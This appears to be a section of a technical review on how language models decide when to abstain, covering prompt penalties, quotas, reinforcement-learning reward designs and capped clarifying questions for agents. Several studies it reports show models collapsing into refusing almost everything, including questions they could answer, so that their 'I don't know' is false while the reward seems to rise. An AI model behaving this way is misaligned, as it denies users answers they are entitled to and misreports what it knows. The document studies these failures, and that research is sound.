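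Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models act on the confidence they state. Their test, RiskEval, also uses penalties of up to 100 points. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their abstention rates changed much as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the decisions of DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 12% of the time when the penalty for an error was ten points or more. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

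Wang and colleagues then used an external rule to apply the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a scale where always abstaining scores 0 and getting everything wrong scores about −1, GPT-5-mini improved from −0.54 to −0.09, and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to just below zero. GPT-5-nano probably improved because it rarely stated enough confidence to answer under the rule. All ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. Much of the improvement therefore came from abstaining more, and the stated confidences were poorly calibrated. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence was 89%, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points.

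These results seem to conflict with the trial in which frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. One likely reason is that the prompts in the penalty studies give the penalty for an error and leave the model to work out the threshold, while Kalai and colleagues' rubric states the threshold and offers credit for abstaining.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the credit matters far more than the penalty. They gave GPT-5 mini PopQA questions and told it how many points each outcome would earn. After every abstention, they made the model give its best guess to see what it would have answered. The confidence thresholds in the table follow from the announced points.

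| Points for correct / wrong / abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never worth answering | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had no visible effect. Raising the reward for abstaining a hundredfold cut the share of questions answered from just under 70% to about 43%, based on the table's rates. GPT-5 mini therefore responded to the larger reward, but maximizing its expected score would have required it to stop answering altogether.

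The 12 small checkpoints behaved almost the same when the stated reward for abstaining rose from 0.5 to 0.9. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstaining matters more than the size of the reward. If so, the results would be compatible.

GPT-5-mini's behaviour across these studies depEnds strongly on the form of the instruction. It almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when the prompt told it to guess, but it was among the models that barely adjusted to penalties in RiskEval, and it ignored a 100-point penalty on PopQA. The model can change how often it abstains, but just stating the penalty for errors doesn't make it do so.

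Permission to abstain can make a model abstain too often. When Zong and colleagues simply told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of PopQA questions it answered fell from 97% to 29%, and it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Given the same instruction, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%.

Asking the model to state its confidence made its abstentions more selective. I-CALM combines that request with points announced in the prompt and a few principles about truthfulness and evidence. With all three, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and giving 81% of its right ones. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, and its abstentions were less closely related to whether its answers were wrong.

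As a rough test of misplacement in the same experiments, Zong and colleagues compared each model's decisions to answer or decline with a cut-off on its stated confidence that withheld the same number of answers. The cut-off separated right from wrong answers slightly better for GPT-5 mini, but the model's own decisions did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and much better for Llama-3-8B. A model's choice of what to decline can therefore contain information that its stated confidence lacks.

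### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Models that ignore penalties may still abstain because they are unsure. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four answers. They measured each model's confidence, then asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second much better than the questions' difficulty, subject or wording did.

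They then changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activations. They took the model's average activations on questions where it was confident and subtracted the average for questions where it wasn't. Adding this difference while the model processed new questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower its confidence. The abstention rate was 28.2% without any change, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

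This is good evidence that an internal signal related to confidence causes abstention. But the signal may include a general willingness to answer, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups of questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining. Between the two extremes, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while the accuracy of the answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that Gemma got about half of the additional questions right, so the signal affected how often it abstained much more than the accuracy of its answers.

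GPT-4o was also too ready to abstain. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the fifth option, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 30.0% of the full set right. Unless many of its other answers changed, it had been right on roughly 60% of the questions it now declined. The prompt encouraged this because it falsely stated that some questions might have no correct answer and included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

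*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a similar effect that Ling and colleagues found with true/false questions, where adding an "Unknown" option inflated abstention.

In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its own confidence had about as much influence on the decision as the threshold did. But it was still far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, although the instruction called for an answer at any threshold below 80%.

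With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the threshold, abstaining less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma responded to the threshold with that wording, so an operator who tried only the original would have wrongly concluded that it lacked the ability.

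### What models might do with a quota in the prompt

None of these experiments set a quota, so applying their results to quotas is an inference. To ration abstentions well, a model has to change its answering threshold as the remaining questions and abstentions run down. The 12 small checkpoints didn't adjust to a threshold even when the prompt stated it, so they are unlikely to work out a changing one.

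A model given a quota could still misplace its abstentions badly. A quota in a prompt resembles an instruction about the form of the replies, and such instructions strongly affected these models. Suppose a model abstains on 91% of questions but obeys a cap of 20 per hundred. It would use all its abstentions by about the 22nd question, then answer the other 78 regardless of its confidence. "I don't know" would mostly mean that a question came early in the list. The model might also ignore the cap. Its replies would then be no less honest than before, but the quota would have failed.

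Showing the model the whole list of questions might help, since the checkpoints chose well which few questions to answer on TriviaQA and PopQA. But those questions were asked separately, and ranking a hundred questions in one prompt is a different task.

Larger models are more likely to hoard abstentions, because some of them respond more to stated thresholds. When the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was right, OLMo 2's response to the threshold was 0.01 with seven billion parameters and 0.25 with 32 billion. Qwen3's was 0.15 with eight billion and 0.46 with 14 billion. When the larger Qwen3 had to judge its own answers, it abstained on only 3.4 percentage points more questions at a 90% threshold than at 50%. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' trial adjusted their abstentions, but not enough at high thresholds.

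A more responsive model could place its abstentions better, since saving the only abstention in the ten-question example made it more likely to go to the question the model knew least about. A more capable model might therefore save its abstentions more often and misplace fewer of them, while giving more low-confidence answers early in the list.

The consistency test for thresholds suggests a way to check this. If a model uses its quota well, any question it declines with one abstention left should also be declined with two left, provided the number of remaining questions is the same. An experimenter could repeat a question with different numbers of abstentions left and count how often the model instead declines with fewer left but answers with more. Requiring a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, would show whether the model had declined the questions it would have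 got wrong. The experiment would also need a control prompt that mentions the abstention reply but sets no quota, because mentioning the reply can change abstention rates far more than the incentive does.

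## Controlling the abstention rate during reinforcement learning

Because stating a penalty in the prompt changes so little, developers often build the penalty into training. TruthRL uses a *ternary reward* that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the three-outcome score with L = 1, so a model scores best by abstaining when its confidence is below 50%. In practice, training can instead push the abstention rate close to 100% or to zero, and developers have looked for ways to keep it in between.

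### How training reaches an extreme

Most of these methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Like the algorithm that Bottman and Oblomkov used, GRPO compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same question. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The division matters when a group contains only two kinds of reply. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that if a share ρ of the replies earns the higher reward, the learning signals are

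$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}\quad\text{and}\quad-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

The sizes of the rewards no longer affect the training signal. If two of eight replies are "I don't know" and six are wrong, each abstention gets a signal of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, most of the signal about when to abstain comes from groups of replies that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, training favours abstaining whenever it earns a higher reward than an error. With the ternary reward and batches of 64, their model soon abstained on everything. All its replies then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning.

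By contrast, ordinary accuracy rewards in the same study drove abstentions to zero early in training. A second stage rewarded abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer, but abstentions didn't return because the model no longer produced any to reinforce.

Developers usually add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for drifting away from the original model's behaviour. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why this may not prevent a collapse. Let σ be the model's probability of answering a question, v the log odds of answering, and v₀ those log odds in the original model. If answering scores m on average and the penalty has strength β, training changes v in proportion to

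$$\sigma(1-\sigma)\,\big[\,m-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

The factor in front multiplies both the push from the reward and the pull back towards the original model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The pull towards the original model therefore weakens as the model stops answering.

If training could adjust each question separately, the model would stop answering only the questions where m is negative. But questions share the model's parameters, so points lost on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the model drifts towards abstaining on everything. One condition is that answering every training question would lose points on average. As this happens, the average reward rises towards zero, so the model appears to be improving.

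The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, and let the model choose with its first token whether to answer. On 500 separate questions that it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When made to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so nearly all its abstentions on these questions were false claims of ignorance. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions kept the median at 1.000. In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

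Those experiments did not divide by the standard deviation, but doing so causes a further distortion once answers become rare. A group of G replies then contains at most one answer, and that answer's signal is √(G−1) if it is right and −√(G−1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. Training therefore favours answering whenever confidence exceeds 50%, even when the penalty is 4.5 points and the model should answer only above 82%.

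Che and colleagues propose using the separate confidence report described earlier and applying a threshold only when the model is in use. They also award two points for a correct answer instead of one, because the expected RLCR reward, p², is flat at p = 0 and gives a model that has stopped attempting a question no incentive to resume. With this change, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%.

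A ternary reward doesn't always lead to collapse. Che and colleagues chose training questions on which a model would lose points by answering every one. They suggest that TruthRL avoided a runaway collapse because its training questions may not have met that condition. They didn't test refusals in free-form text.

### Turning the reward up and down

A developer might try to set the abstention rate by changing the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention r, a model maximizes its expected reward by abstaining when its probability of being correct is below (1 + r)/2. Raising r from −0.5 to 0.5 should therefore move this threshold smoothly from 25% to 75%.

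When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards across that range, the share of questions answered barely changed. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 73.9% of questions at a reward of −0.5 and 72.7% at 0.5. On PopQA, the share Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the reward for abstaining increased. This weak effect is consistent with how rewards are normalised within each group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions get the same signal from any abstention reward that is higher than the reward for an error.

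Other models can respond much more strongly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions from MedMCQA, with "I don't know" as an extra option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Abstentions, Granite-3.3-2B | Abstentions, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
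| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% between rewards of −0.25 and 0, but it chose which extra questions to decline only slightly better than chance. Its right answers fell by 31 percentage points and its wrong answers by 40, so if its answers were otherwise unchanged, it would have answered about 44% of the newly declined questions correctly. Declining at random would have given 50%. Qwen was more selective. Between the lowest and highest rewards, only about 30% of the answers it gave up were right, compared with 61% of all its answers at the lowest reward. Each test used only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

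### A soft quota for each batch

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) control the rate more directly in *To Answer or to Abstain*. Their method, AWA-RL, trains a model that searches Wikipedia before it answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an error earns 0. The reward for an abstention depends on the question and on how often the model is abstaining in the current batch. Because the reward depends on the abstention rate, the method acts as a soft quota.

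Before this training begins, a version of the model that never abstains attempts each question several times. Its success rate, p, is the estimate of how well the model can answer. AWA-RL raises any estimate below 5% to 5%, then calculates

$$p^*=p^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, is called the "courage" factor. The base reward for abstaining is 1 − p*. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, the reward for abstaining is 0.70 when γ is 1 and 0.21 when γ is 0.2, so lower values of γ encourage the model to answer more often.

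The target rate μ for a batch is the average of 1 − p* over its questions. If the model abstains on a larger share a, its excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess is

$$e=\frac{a-\mu}{1-\mu},$$

and the reward for an abstention becomes

$$r=(1-e)(1-p^*)-e.$$

If the model abstains too little, let s be the shortfall as a fraction of the target, (μ − a)/μ. The reward is then

$$r=(1-s)(1-p^*)+s.$$

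Abstaining on the whole batch lowers the reward to −1 for every question, and never abstaining raises it to 1.

At a courage of 1, and assuming that p is still the model's true chance of success, answering is better when p is greater than r. With too many abstentions, this gives a threshold of

$$\frac{1-2e}{2-e},$$

and with too few it gives 1/(2 − s). The table shows the effect when the target is 50%.

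| Share of the batch declined | Answering threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 75% | 0% |

When the model abstains half as often as the target, abstaining on a question earns 0.7, while giving an answer it has 60% confidence in earns 0.6 on average. Saying "I don't know" therefore earns more even though the model would probably get the question right. An exact quota causes the same distortion on an easy batch, but here the distortion weakens as the abstention rate approaches the target.

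AWA-RL's adjustment preserves the order of the questions' abstention rewards. Suppose the base reward for abstaining is 0.7 on a hard question and 0.3 on an easier one. At e = 0.2, these become 0.36 and 0.04, so abstaining still earns more on the harder question, but the difference shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that a limit on unnecessary refusals is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each one, which would lower both rewards by the same amount. AWA-RL instead lowers the reward by 0.34 on the harder question and 0.26 on the easier one.

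However, the order comes from the first estimates, which may go out of date as the model learns. Suppose the model's success rate has risen from 30% to 65% on question A and from 50% to 55% on question B. At a courage of 1, with the batch on target, abstaining earns 0.7 on A and 0.5 on B. The reward itself then causes misplacement, because the best policy is to decline A and answer B even though the model is now more likely to get A right.

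A courage below 1 also changes the threshold for answering in a way that Zhang, Fan and colleagues don't account for in their stated reasoning. They compare the reward for abstaining, 1 − p*, with p*, but an answer earns a reward of 1 with the true probability p. At a courage of 0.2, their comparison would favour answering every question, because even the minimum estimate of 5% becomes a p* of 55%. Comparing 1 − p* with p instead puts the threshold at about 25%.

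If the estimates are evenly spread, the target abstention rate at this courage level is about 17%, but a 25% threshold would produce 25% abstentions. The excess lowers the reward, and the two effects balance at about 21%. Under a soft quota, the abstention rate can therefore settle away from its target even when the model follows the best policy.

These thresholds describe the best policy under the rewards, which GRPO may not reach. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, normalisation again removes the size of r, so only its sign matters. The sign turns negative at a smaller excess for easy questions than for hard ones. At a courage of 0.2, it turns negative at e = 0.11 for a question with a 50% success rate and at e = 0.31 for one with a 5% rate. The batch adjustment can therefore reverse the push towards abstaining, starting with the easier questions. A small fixed reward can't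 reverse that push.

### What AWA-RL achieved

Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. With no preparatory training and no reward for abstaining, the model refused 1.7% of questions and got 49.3% right. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it refused 99.9%, even though a reward that small should make abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of success is below 5%.

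Training was much more stable after a "cold start", in which the model first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. The table compares the two methods from that starting point. Precision is the share of given answers that are correct, and accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Training after the cold start | Refusals | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
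| Fixed reward of 0 | 1.2% | 0.559 | 0.552 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 23.9% | 0.649 | 0.488 |
| Fixed reward of 0.4 | 33.8% | 0.708 | 0.469 |
| AWA-RL, courage 0.2 | 19.2% | 0.662 | 0.529 |
| AWA-RL, courage 0.25 | 22.5% | 0.664 | 0.509 |
| AWA-RL, courage 0.5 | 30.6% | 0.699 | 0.484 |
| AWA-RL, courage 1 | 38.3% | 0.738 | 0.458 |

A courage of 0.2 scored best on the study's combined measure of precision and accuracy. Compared with a fixed reward of 0, it raised refusals by 18 points. Most of these replaced wrong answers, which fell by about 16 points, while right answers fell by 2.3.

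AWA-RL is only modestly more accurate than a fixed reward when their refusal rates are similar. At a courage of 0.25, AWA-RL led to 22.5% refusals and an accuracy of 0.509, while a fixed reward of 0.2 led to 23.9% refusals and an accuracy of 0.488. After the cold start, a fixed reward also changed the refusal rate gradually, so the cold start accounts for much of the improvement in control.

Without a cold start, AWA-RL avoided a total collapse but was less reliable. Refusals rose from 36.0% to 39.5% when the courage was lowered from 1 to 0.5, which should have reduced them. At a courage of 1, the rates of correct and wrong answers were each 17 percentage points lower than with a fixed reward of 0. Half of the extra refusals in effect replaced correct answers, although part of the loss may have come from the model learning to search less well.

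Zhang, Fan and colleagues didn't measure whether the model refused the questions it was least certain about, which is the main question for honesty. They measured accuracy, refusal rate, precision, and a combination of precision and accuracy. A refusal that prevents an error improves precision whether the model's confidence was 5% or 45%. To detect misplaced refusals, the researchers would have to make the model answer the questions it refused, estimate its success rate on each, and compare those rates with its rates on the questions it chose to answer.

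Two features of the training make that check more important. Zhang, Fan and colleagues removed every training question that the model always got wrong in a trial run, so the model had no direct practice on the questions where "I don't know" is most clearly true. They also added a separate reward for citing the right documents and gave it more weight than the reward for answering or abstaining. The thresholds derived above leave out the citation reward.

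### Estimating what the model knows during training

KARL avoids outdated estimates by using the replies sampled at each training step. If at least one reply in the group is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable and rewards correct answers with 1, while errors and abstentions both receive −1. If no reply is correct, abstentions receive 1 and errors receive −1. KARL does not set a target abstention rate.

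The confidence at which abstaining becomes worthwhile depends on what the rest of the group does. Suppose a group has eight replies and the other seven are all answers, each right with probability p. Abstaining earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, so it beats answering when

$$(1-p)^7>p,$$

which is true below about 20%. If the other seven all abstain, the group contains no correct answer unless the eighth reply supplies one, and abstaining always earns 1. A model that has stopped answering a question therefore keeps earning a reward for claiming not to know it.

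To reduce this risk, Gao and colleagues begin with a stage in which half of the questions carry an ordinary accuracy reward, then apply the KARL reward to all questions. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, with abstentions making up the remaining replies.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 44.5% |
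| Accuracy reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

KARL made both models answer more often than TruthRL did, but whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With a one-point penalty per error, Llama scores 26.0 points per hundred questions with KARL and 23.4 with TruthRL. Qwen scores 2.1 with KARL and 6.8 with TruthRL, because most of its extra answers were wrong. Both models do better with KARL on the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use, because it also penalises heavy abstention.

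Adjusting the share of questions that get an accuracy reward in the first stage does not reliably control the abstention rate either. Llama's final abstention rate was 50.0% when that share was 0%, 35.5% at 25%, 40.6% at 50%, 47.0% at 75% and zero at 100%.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also estimate difficulty from the group, but they adjust the learning signal after normalisation. They add 1 − 2p̂ to the signal for each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right. The addition is 0.6 if one answer is right and four are wrong, and −0.6 if four are right and one is wrong. Changing the reward instead would also alter the group's average and weaken the signal for rare correct answers on hard questions. When they tried this, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL.

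The addition is zero when half of the attempts are right, so TIAR keeps TruthRL's 50% threshold and only strengthens the incentives on either side of it. It doesn't correct an excessive abstention rate. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, it adds a full unit to the signal for abstaining, which could worsen the trap that Gao and colleagues describe.

TIAR beat TruthRL on only 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, with almost no change in average accuracy, and each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps. AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer when they should, but many of its questions have false premises or missing details, so declining them doesn't show that a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

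### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

A developer could instead train one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. This controls what an abstention means and lets the abstention rate vary with the questions. Wu and colleagues tried this with Explicit Risk Thresholding, which varied the threshold during training and set the penalty for errors to match. However, their model's error rates hardly changed with the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues train a separate model for each penalty in their method, Reinforced Hesitation, and argue that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every preference about risk.

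He and colleagues blame the training method. For a threshold τ, the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, −τ/(1 − τ) for an error and 0 for an abstention, so the threshold changes only the penalty for errors. Normalisation removes the threshold's effect in any group with only two of these three kinds of reply, and groups with all three were rare. Their alternative, RLEC, subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

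Large penalties could dominate training, since an error at a threshold τ of 90% loses nine points. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − τ)^b and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. This scaling doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile. Once b reaches 1, an error at the 90% threshold loses 0.9 points and a correct answer earns 0.1.

With this training, Qwen3-4B-Base abstained on about 19% of questions when the stated threshold was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Adding the division back made the abstention rates for different thresholds nearly identical, which is good evidence for He and colleagues' explanation.

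RLEC also provides some evidence that the model abstained more often on questions it would have answered wrongly. On the AIME competition problems, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as the threshold rose. At low thresholds, the model withheld many errors while the share of right answers hardly changed.

RLEC worked much less well on obscure facts. He and colleagues measured how far answer accuracy fell short of the stated threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. A model whose answers were all wrong would fall short by 45 points. On SimpleQA Verified, the shortfall was 38.1 points after RLEC and 38.9 after ordinary accuracy training. The model abstained more often, but nearly all the answers it still gave were wrong.

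*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports a failed attempt at such training. Its reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-14B also left out the division by the standard deviation, but raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only 2.0 points. The reduction was 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold, so there is no sign that rewards matched to the stated threshold taught the model to adjust.

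Those runs used 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for an error throughout, which is the RLEC reward with b fixed at 1. He and colleagues found that this version also failed to separate the thresholds in their experiments. The amount of training may also matter, since the Qwen3-14B runs used 504 questions each and RLEC used 30,000.

### Fixing the share of refusals in the training data

Developers can also influence the abstention rate by choosing how many refusals the model sees in training. Reinforcement can't strengthen a reply that the model never gives, so developers often teach refusals first. Jha and colleagues found that Granite almost never said "I don't know" to open-ended maths questions before training, and reinforcement learning alone left its abstention rate at zero.

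*Mem-π* (2026) found a similar dependence on the starting point in a model that learned when to abstain from giving an agent advice based on past experience. The model's abstention rate settled within roughly 100 steps when it started at about half, but when it started near zero, it rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the same level.

The share of refusals in the data doesn't carry over to the trained model's behaviour, though. Zhang, Fan and colleagues varied that share by adding refusals to the examples the model imitated, and by adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning with and without a cold start.

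| Share added to the training data | Refusals after imitation | Refusals after reinforcement learning from scratch | Refusals after a cold start and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 13.1% | 29.3% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 10.7% | 52.2% | 1.8% |

The same 30% share produced refusal rates from 1.8% to 52.2%. At the high end, accuracy also fell from 47.2% to 30.5%.

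The choice of which questions are paired with refusals in training also matters. In one experiment, Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the correct answers in Granite's training data with "I don't know", then used reinforcement learning. The abstention rate then changed more gradually with the reward than before. On MedMCQA, it rose from 3% to 13%, 21%, 38%, 42% and 73% as the reward for abstaining went from −0.5 to 0.

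But only 34% to 49% of the answers the model still gave were right, compared with 46.8% for the original model when it had to answer every question. The random labels had taught it to say "I don't know" as readily when it knew the answer as when it didn't.

When Jha and colleagues instead placed the refusals on questions that Granite had got wrong, the model kept its original accuracy on MedMCQA but abstained on only 4% to 8% of questions. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.1 barely changed this rate.

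## Agents allowed only a few questions or requests for help

Training can raise or lower a model's abstention rate, but none of those methods limits the model to a fixed number of abstentions. Some recent tests of agents come closest to testing such a quota directly on language models, although they limit requests for help rather than admissions of ignorance. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a shop's order system. In these tests, it can ask its user only a few questions or call on a stronger model only a few times.

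### Why help belongs in a different place

A model gains most from abstaining on the question it knows least about, because that is where answering would lose the most. It may gain little from asking for help on that question, since the help may not improve its answer much.

*1 Billion Pages = 1 Million Dollars?* (2012) describes a program, built before today's language models, that played the quiz show "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?" A player has three lifelines, such as phoning a friend, and can walk away with the winnings so far. The program used a decision tree to choose its moves, and it estimated its chances on later questions from its past record at each level of difficulty. By one of its formulas, a lifeline raises the chance of a right answer from p to

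$$2p-p^2 = 1-(1-p)^2,$$

as a second, independent attempt would. The increase is p(1 − p), which is 9 percentage points at 10% confidence and 25 at 50%. Under the three-outcome score with L = 1, a lifeline therefore gains 0.18 points at 10% confidence and 0.50 at 50%. Abstaining gains 0.80 points at 10% and nothing at 50%. A player with one lifeline should spend it on a half-known question, whereas a player with one abstention should spend it on the nearly unknown one.

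An agent may therefore be using good judgement when it asks for help with something it half knows and guesses at something it knows less well. An experimenter can call that request misplaced only if they know how much the help would have improved each answer.

The quiz program rationed its lifelines because its designers built in a calculation for when to use them. No published test appears to give a language model a fixed number of passes or lifelines for a list of questions of known difficulty and record where it uses them. *BudgetMLAgent* (Gandhi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "lifeline" more loosely. In that system, a free model, Gemini-Pro, planned machine-learning projects and could call GPT-4 up to five times per run. The average cost per run fell from $0.931 with GPT-4 alone to $0.054, and the success rate rose from 23% to 33%. But the system also called GPT-4 automatically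 when the planner kept producing badly formatted replies or repeating an action. Those calls counted toward the five, so a used lifeline doesn't show that the planner recognised it was stuck.

Clarifying questions, which ask the user for missing information or a decision, differ from admissions of ignorance in other ways. A needless question mainly wastes the user's time, whereas a needless "I don't know" is false. An agent can ask several questions in one message. It also has less reason to save a question than a model has to save an abstention, because an early answer can guide every later step.

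### Caps of one, two and three questions

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested caps on questions with eight models, from Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-6-Astra. The 382 tasks covered customer service in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer, who opened with a vague request and gave details only when asked. A shopper might say "Find me milks & creams" and leave out the dietary requirements, package size and price limit.

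The prompt stated how many optional questions the agent could ask and advised using them where the answer would change what the agent did. Once the agent reached the limit, the system refused further questions and instructed it to proceed with the information it had. Agents could ask fewer questions than the limit.

Clarifications, optional confirmations and suggestions counted against the allowance. Steps that the company's written policy required, such as checking the customer's identity, did not count. A message with several optional questions counted once, as did one that mixed optional and required questions. A separate model classified the messages, and its labels matched those of human annotators 91% of the time.

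Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rated the value of each question from 0 to 10. Its input included the conversation up to that point but not the reply or the outcome. A question scored high only if the conversation didn't already contain the answer, the agent couldn't look it up, the task needed it and the user could supply it. When annotators compared pairs of questions, GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with them 90% of the time. Each question counted as one unit of user attention, plus up to one unit for being hard to read and up to one for having little value.

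The table gives averages over all models and areas, with reward and question value on scales of 0 to 100.

| Questions allowed | Questions asked per task | Attention cost saved | Task reward | Share of the gain from asking | Question value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 0% | – |
| One | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 49% | 73 |
| Two | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 71% | 69 |
| Three | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 80% | 66 |
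| No limit | 2.84 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 64 |

The capped agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. These percentages understate the effect of the caps, because agents that couldn't ask anything still earned 35.4 points. Asking added 14 points, and a cap of one question removed about half of that gain.

Compared with a cap of three questions, unlimited asking added 1.8 points of reward per extra unit of user attention, about half the average for unlimited asking overall. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention is therefore better off with the cap. A hard cap was also the only dependable way to limit questions. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention they used by only 16%.

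The averages hide large differences between models. On telecom tasks with no cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A tight cap removes much of the gain for a model that asks useful questions. On the same tasks, allowing GPT-6-Astra a second question added 12.8 points, and allowing a third added another 5.9.

The caps were also less strict than they sound, because agents put about two questions in each message. Under a cap of one, 64.1% of messages contained more than one question, compared with 52.5% without a cap. On shopping tasks, where one message can ask about size, colour and price together, agents with a cap of one kept 93% of the gain from asking, compared with only 20% to 35% in the other three areas. A quota on abstentions could be similarly loose if a model could cover several questions with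 one "I don't know".

How agents handled the details they couldn't ask for matters most for honesty. The system told them to use reasonable defaults and their best judgement, but the scores don't record whether they told the customer which details they had guessed.

### Whether the agents chose better questions

Question value averaged 69.4 across the three caps, compared with 63.5 without a cap. Much of this rise probably came from cutting off later, less valuable questions, so it doesn't show that the agents chose better. For example, if an agent would ask three questions worth 8, 6 and 4 in that order, a cap of one raises the average from 6 to 8 even if the agent asks the same first question. Clarifications made up 76% of questions without a cap and 94% with a cap of one, and Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues report that the cap mainly removed later requests. A better test would compare a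 capped agent's questions with the first ones it asks without a cap.

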